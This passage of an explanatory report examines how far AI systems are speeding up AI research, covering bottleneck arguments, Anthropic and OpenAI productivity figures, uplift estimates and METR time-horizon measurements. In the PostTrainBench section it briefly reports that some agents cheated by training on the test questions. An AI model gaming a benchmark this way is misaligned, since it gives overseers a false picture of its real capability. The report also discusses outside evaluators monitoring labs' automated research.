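Training runs of three months or more are the clearest example of a process that extra researchers can't speed up. In the worked case above, rounds of that length turned a singularity into merely very fast growth. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit an automated lab, but they mention two ways around them. A lab can keep improving one model through post-training without starting again, and more efficient training lets it reach a given level of capability with a shorter run.

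The second of these could matter a lot if progress became fast. Suppose training efficiency doubled every month. A lab that waited a month before starting what is now a three-month run could use the better methods to train an equally good model in six weeks, finishing two weeks earlier than if it had started immediately. Labs would have little reason to start three-month runs, so the length of today's runs is partly a choice that suits the current pace of progress.

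The time a training run or experiment takes can't shrink to nothing. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, points out that some of the computations in each can't start until earlier ones finish. A lab with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs something like faster chips to shorten each one.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extends this point from chips to researchers. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. The standard equation for r has no such limit, as Ho and Whitfill also point out.

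Trammell therefore adds another factor he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams are an example. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to coordinate them. If a lab had 20 million AI researchers but could coordinate only 10,000, the rest would mostly duplicate one another's work, and running 40 million would make no difference.

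What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the coordination improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual calculation based on r still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

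A lab can't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every version of a ten-trillion-parameter model, even if each parameter could take only two values, would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

AI researchers have advantages over human ones, because a new copy starts with everything the existing copies know, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But their similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks further training should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

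Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI could also speed up research by becoming more intelligent, which doesn't require coordinating a larger group. But he objects that forecasts of when the explosion will happen leave out a factor that might matter a great deal and that researchers have barely studied. Historical data are of little use because the shortage in the past was usually of researchers.

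He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could see at what group size the extra agents start repeating one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. This looks like one of the cheaper open questions about bottlenecks to make progress on.

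### Broader objections

Some sceptics reject the idea at a more basic level. The best-known example is *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, tools and a culture as well as on a brain or a program, and that people's circumstances limit their achievements more than their brains do. By his reasoning, a program that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by its circumstances too.

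He also argued from the history of science, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making more discoveries. Yet he judged that bottlenecks and diminishing returns had kept scientific progress roughly linear, despite an enormous increase in the resources devoted to it.

In a published reply, Yudkowsky pointed to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Better brains evidently made a very large difference there, and they gave people culture and tools. The historical argument also can't settle whether the loop would overcome diminishing returns, because it relies on the record of human science, whose workforce has grown slowly and, unlike that of an automated lab, can't be copied.

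Chollet's point about circumstances holds up better. An AI system in a data centre still depends on chips it can't make quickly and experiments it can't skip. The arguments about compute, feedback and waiting time are more precise versions of the same worry. They make it possible to ask how much each factor would slow progress, which Chollet doesn't attempt in his essay.

Ord reports that Chollet, in a 2019 paper, defined intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently, which means more capability per unit of input, such as data or compute. This definition is easier to reconcile with an intelligence explosion than his earlier essay. Much of software progress consists of reducing the data and compute that models need to learn the same range of skills, which makes them more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

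A final objection is that the loop might work but stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, where discussions often assume an explosion would end. Ord lists several earlier limits. Even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and even the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. The data available during the explosion may lack whole kinds of knowledge, especially those that people find hard to put into words. AI systems might also become so large and complicated that they get increasingly hard to improve, much as Good feared for a brain with too many neurons. Nobody knows how far above human ability any of these limits lies, and different explosions might stop at different ones.

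## AI systems writing the code at AI companies

AI systems have taken over more of programming than of any other part of AI research. They now write most of the code at Anthropic, and engineers there produce several times as much code as they did two years ago. The effect on the speed of AI progress is less clear, because some of the extra code may be of little use and research involves more than writing code.

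### Anthropic's figures

Four figures from Anthropic are cited most often. The company published the first three in June 2026 and the fourth in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | Share of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code in May 2026 that its records attribute to Claude |
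| 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 |
| 4 times | Median estimate by 130 research staff in March 2026 of their output with the model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI |
| 26%, up from 1% | Share of the work of developing models that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision, in August and March 2026 |

Merging code means accepting it into the shared codebase. Claude's share of merged lines was in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code generated by other software.

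The 80% and the eightfold increase don't quite fit together. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the new total, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times as much code per engineer as was merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all of it. Engineers probably don't write more code by hand than they did then, and one said in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any in about five months. More likely, Claude's share is well above 80%, or automatically generated code makes up much of the rest.

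An authorship share is also a poor measure of how much work people still do. An engineer may describe a feature in detail, reject Claude's first two attempts and correct the third, and Claude will still be credited with nearly all the lines. The 26% figure is closer to a measure of labour, because a task counts only if Claude does most of it from a high-level instruction. The figure rose from 1% in five months, but a threshold like this can exaggerate a change. If Claude was already just short of the threshold on many tasks in March, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past it at once.

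### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top 10% by usage were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for a combined 3.1 hours for every hour of an eight-hour human workday. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build the computing infrastructure.

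These figures measure effort, so six hours of an agent's work count the same whether they lead to a dead end or a breakthrough. OpenAI's count of experiments comes closer to measuring research. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that time, so agents may not explain all of the increase.

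OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their work. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

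OpenAI's internal help desks provide more persuasive evidence that agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had no obvious reason to ask for less help unless they were getting it elsewhere.

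OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these numbers, because hard-to-automate tasks and limited compute are likely to hold it back.

### From lines of code to useful code

Estimating how much eight times as much code speeds up AI progress takes several steps, and the gain shrinks at each one. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and ignores quality. The company says it does not reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding.

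AI systems may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa looked for evidence of this in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and their finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Using Kwa's central figure of 1.83, eight times as many lines would contain about 4.4 times as much functionality.

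That figure comes from ten people using much older models. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than a factor of about two at Anthropic, because of when the increase happened. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was probably writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem much wordier.

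People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's colleagues at METR built a web page for watching their agents, and redid a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. At Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were worth having, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to them for four years, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of labour saved.

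Code output has also risen sharply outside the labs. GitHub, the platform where most of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. The amount of useful software probably hasn't grown as much.

METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would not merge many AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's tests. This is a good reason to distrust benchmark scores as a measure of useful work, but it is less of a problem for Anthropic's 80% figure, which includes only merged code.

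However, merging is a weaker check if reviewers are overwhelmed. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. Anthropic tested this tool on its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is impressive, since good engineers had missed those bugs, but the tool would still have missed the rest.

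Anthropic's other evidence suggests that the quality of Claude's work is improving, but part of it relies on Claude models judging Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly completed the task without needing correction. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

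### From useful code to research labour

Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to one another. If they spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only that half, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of two. Kwa nevertheless estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. He bases this estimate on how much extra code they chose to produce.

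He starts with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median answer when he asked people what seemed reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The factor by which AI assistance multiplies useful output is called uplift. The result depends heavily on β, since a coding share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3.

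The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. This may be wrong, but Kwa shows that the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how well one kind of work can replace the other, as long as people divide their time sensibly. If code and other work were needed in fixed proportions, researchers with instant coding could at most double their other work, by spending all their time on it, and would want only twice as much code. Since they actually produced eight times as much, the extra code must have been worth something to them.

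Kwa also considers that AI may help more with unimportant code than with important code. Accounting for this lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adding his correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08. But he also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made the other work 1.3 times as productive, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that researchers spend their time wherever it helps research most. Kwa himself calls this "somewhat dubious", because directing agents can be fun and people may do more of it than they should. If so, the volume of code is much weaker evidence of its value. A comment under the LessWrong copy of Kwa's note describes a related problem in product development, where AI makes it easier to test ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the note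 as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

### What staff believe and what trials measured

Asking people how much AI helps them is simpler than inferring it from their code, but the answers depend on what they think the question means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit, distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain:

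- **Faster staff:** AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- **More staff:** AI is as useful as having four times as many employees with the same mix of skills.
- **Faster current tasks:** the work people did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI.

Making staff four times faster is worth more than having four times as many people, because a larger staff needs more coordination and some of its work overlaps. The speed-up on current tasks can be misleading because people now choose tasks that suit AI, such as Anthropic's 800 fixes. Anthropic's March survey tried to avoid this by asking about projects people would have worked on anyway, though busy respondents might not have made the distinction.

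Redwood Research's post estimates the uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.55 in the first sense, and 1.75 for research engineering alone. It describes this as a guess with low confidence, but suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 uses nearly the same definition of uplift, so the gap between the two is a real disagreement.

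The best-known reason to distrust such self-reports is a 2025 trial in which METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The slowdown came partly from inexperience with AI, and the trial is weak evidence of how today's far more capable agents affect developers' speed.

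People's ability to judge their own speed has probably improved less than the agents have. The developers in the trial overestimated their productivity with AI by a factor of roughly 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their reported fourfold gain would really be a little under threefold. Their error may have been different, but people evidently can't be relied on to notice even whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

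Engineers and researchers in METR's later survey reported an average uplift of around 2x. METR could not check this with another randomised trial because too many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance is some evidence that the tools help. It would also make a new trial underestimate the gain, because the developers who benefit most are the least likely to take part if they have to do some tasks without AI.

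Surveys at AI companies have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it does not apply directly to the March survey of 130 people. But a larger sample doesn't help if most respondents overestimate the uplift, and Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than fourfold.

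An uplift of 1.5 to 3 in spring 2026 seems more plausible than 4. An uplift near 3 would still be remarkable for tools that could barely write a whole file two years earlier.

### How much uplift would double AI progress

Faster researchers still share the same chips. Redwood Research's post therefore estimates the speed of AI research from both labour and compute:

speed of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

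With compute unchanged, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast. The post assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from this research and one-third from larger training runs, which the uplift doesn't affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast.

Combining this formula with Kwa's estimates shows how much of the original eightfold increase survives.

| Step | Taking every line at face value | Allowing for wordy and low-stakes code |
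|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer | 8 times | 8 times |
| Code after correcting for wordiness | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Research labour | 2.8 times | About 2 times |
| Speed of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |

Even the lower result would be economically valuable, but it is far below eight and well short of the doubling that Anthropic uses as a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Published estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling differ widely.

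| Estimate | What would double | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | The speed of AI research | About 3.5 |
| Redwood Research | Overall AI progress | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Redwood Research understands its model | Overall AI progress | About 8 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall AI progress | About ten times what it had observed |

Kwa and Redwood Research use the same formula for research but get different answers because Kwa leaves out progress from larger training runs. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in capabilities, so Redwood Research's 5.3 is the better comparison, and Kwa's omission makes the threshold look closer than it is.

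The exponent on labour matters more than this difference. Redwood Research's post calls values from 0.3 to 0.7 "somewhat plausible". At 0.7, an uplift of 3.7 would double overall progress, while at 0.3 doubling it would take an uplift of about 21. Nobody has measured the exponent well, largely for the same reasons that researchers can't yet say how easily labour can replace compute.

In its description of Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." If the observed uplift is the fourfold gain from its survey, the required uplift would be around 40. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate, and its formula implies that an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. For that uplift to only double the speed, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25,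 which is below the plausible range.

The statement is easier to defend if Anthropic believed the real uplift was much lower than its survey figure. Ten times an uplift of 1.5 is 15, and progress would double at that level if the exponent were about 0.34. This suggests Anthropic may not have taken that figure literally, but it had not published the calculation, so outsiders could only guess.

A later finding suggests a stronger effect. METR's staff judged in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. They tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If AI alone had raised the pace of overall progress by 80%, Redwood Research's formula would require an uplift of a little over 4. Either uplift rose a great deal after the spring, or research responds more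 strongly to labour than the formula assumes, or the measured pace overstates overall progress. The last is quite possible, since METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method.

Rising compute also speeds up research, so a company that tracks only AI's contribution could underestimate how fast it is moving. Kwa imagines that compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then be about five times as fast, although AI assistance would account for only a doubling. By the time the company crossed its threshold, research could already be moving much faster than before.

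### The companies' interest in the numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents whose benefits they report. A claim that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code also advertises Claude Code, and OpenAI has the same interest in showing that its researchers rely on its agent, Codex. Both companies choose which figures to publish and when. The figures may still be accurate, but customers and investors have reason to be wary of any that lack a clear definition.

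In safety reporting, a company can have an incentive to understate how much AI speeds up its research, because it may have to take further precautions if it reports a doubling of progress. Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and "roughly two" would have been more informative.

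METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully check this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

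Better measurements would help with both incentives. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how far companies have automated their research and how this affects progress and oversight. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the 26%. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

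## AI systems carrying out research tasks

Researchers at a frontier lab write code, run experiments, see projects through to a result and decide what to try next. An AI system that replaced them would have to do all of this. AI systems are already very good at running experiments towards a target that someone else has set, but there is much less evidence that they can choose the target themselves.

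### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons, which express an AI system's ability as a length of human working time, are the most widely cited measure of how much work AI systems can do by themselves. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

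1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a day, and a computer can check the results.
2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for the other tasks.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

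If t is the human time for a task, h the 50% time horizon and k the steepness of the curve, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a k of 1.15, the curve predicts a 92% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 17% chance on an eight-hour one. The predicted chance is 80% for tasks of about 36 minutes, so the agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon.

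The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

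METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a job. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### How the doubling time shortened

The original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth in recent years.

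| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth has been faster in recent years with either set of tasks, but the new tasks make the speedup look larger. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

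Some of the speed-up may also come from how the scale works. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes.

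But growth stayed fast after that. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which means the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's newest figures put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the faster pace largely to reinforcement learning, which labs have been scaling up quickly. It points out that METR's tasks are mostly coding, a skill labs work especially hard to improve in their models.

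### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 few were left. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The horizon would have doubled about every five months since Sonnet 3.7 if the lower figure is right, and about every two months if the higher one is. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20.

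The estimates also came to depend more on the method of analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

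Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Timing more is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could affect its results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR ignores people who fail a task, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because such errors affect old and new models alike. The trend is therefore more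 reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

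### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

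On this task, Claude went from achieving slightly less than a skilled person does in a working day to achieving far more, in less than a year. But Anthropic cautions against reading much into the figure of 52, because it depends on how inefficient the original code was. A lab that has already spent years optimising its training code has much less left to gain. The test also doesn't show how much a person could achieve in a month.

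METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with AI on a similar task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group got in eight, so the newer model made the work about 1.8 times as fast. That gain is useful but much smaller than the jump from 3 to 52 might suggest.

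PostTrainBench, a benchmark by Rank and colleagues (2026), gives an AI agent a small pretrained model, one chip and ten hours to train the model to do well on a particular test. The agent can search the web, and it chooses the data and training method itself. In results from March 2026, the best agent's models scored about 23% on average, compared with 51% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Those developers had far more time and compute, but they also had to make their models good at many things. On a test of using software tools, one agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions.

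AI systems do worse on a lab's everyday tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures from November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models.

These results are far below what METR's horizons would suggest. With a horizon of 40 hours and the same steepness as above, an agent should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI may be counting the hours its own experienced staff would need, and an outsider would take longer. But even if the tasks would take an outsider 15 hours, the curve still predicts a success rate of about 75%. Some of the remaining gap could come from older models among the agents in use, and some from real work being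 messier than a test.

The gap is larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' internal figures with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and similarly found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

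OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it now had the "automated research intern" it had been aiming for. By this it means a system that handles clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, even some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The announcement is compatible with the 46%, since a system working under human direction can ask for help, so an agent that can do some tasks lasting days can still need help with many that last hours.

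### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents ran an open-ended project from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between two scores a method closes. The lower score is the weak supervisor's own, and the higher is the strong model's after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% with only the weak supervisor's help has closed half the gap.

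Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people would work in a full-time week, and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour.

This is the strongest published example of AI systems doing a research project rather than a single task. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a number to improve and a quick way to test whether an idea worked. Choosing a safety problem and finding a fair way to score it can be a large part of the research.

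The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Agents that try many ideas against one score may find methods that work for little beyond the test setup. Methods developed by people often fail at larger scale too. This problem limits how much such projects can speed up a lab, because someone still has to use scarce compute to find out which results hold up.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, which Lu and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes an automated system from outside the big labs. According to Chan and colleagues, the system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

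The team submitted three papers, and one passed review. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do, and often take small or unfinished results. Passing review therefore shows that the system could sometimes produce an adequate minor paper. The reviews date from 2025, however, and today's agents use far more capable models.

### Proofs of open mathematical problems

Mathematics provides much better evidence that AI can do original research. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of open problems, some of which experts had worked on for decades.

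Nobody had solved these problems before, so the solutions can't have been in the training data. This largely refutes the objection that AI systems only recombine what people already know, or at least the objection that recombining it can't lead to major discoveries.

It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to AI research. A proof is either right or wrong, and software can often check it. Mathematicians had also stated the problems precisely and agreed that they were important. A researcher at an AI lab may have to work out why a model behaves oddly, and the question may not have a neat answer. Unlike a mathematical argument, an idea in AI research may also need an experiment that takes weeks on thousands of chips.

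Some AI research resembles mathematics. Finding a training method that reaches the same score with less computation is a well-defined problem, and a lab can test candidate methods on small models. But a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily help. For example, a faster method for multiplying extremely large matrices might not be any faster for matrices of the size that real models use.

Benchmark scores suggest that skill in mathematics and skill in engineering are partly separate. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index that each cover one field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The difference is small, and GPT-6 Astra is still very good at programming.

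Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging doesn't require much originality, and it is usually obvious when the problem is fixed. A company that wanted to remove people from its research would need a system that could debug reliably, even if the system had already proved many theorems.

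### Choosing the next step

Researchers often call the ability to pick promising problems, approaches and experiments "research taste". Most benchmarks don't test it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that these benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out how researchers generate and prioritise ideas.

Anthropic tried to measure one small part of research, choosing the next step, using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models read the record up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model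 in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which its researchers had done badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. A chess player could do well in the same kind of comparison with a grandmaster if it included only the grandmaster's mistakes, because the player would only need to find better moves than those.

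Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every decision in a research session were either a detour or a strong step, more than two-thirds would have to be detours for the judge to prefer the models' suggestions half the time overall, and skilled researchers presumably go wrong less often than that.

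The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. But a sample that small gives the 64% a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the judge was itself a Claude model. The test also covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose the right problem to work on.

Other tests of judgement have mixed results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

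One task in METR's November update had models design new tests for AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

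### Whether AI can take over research judgement

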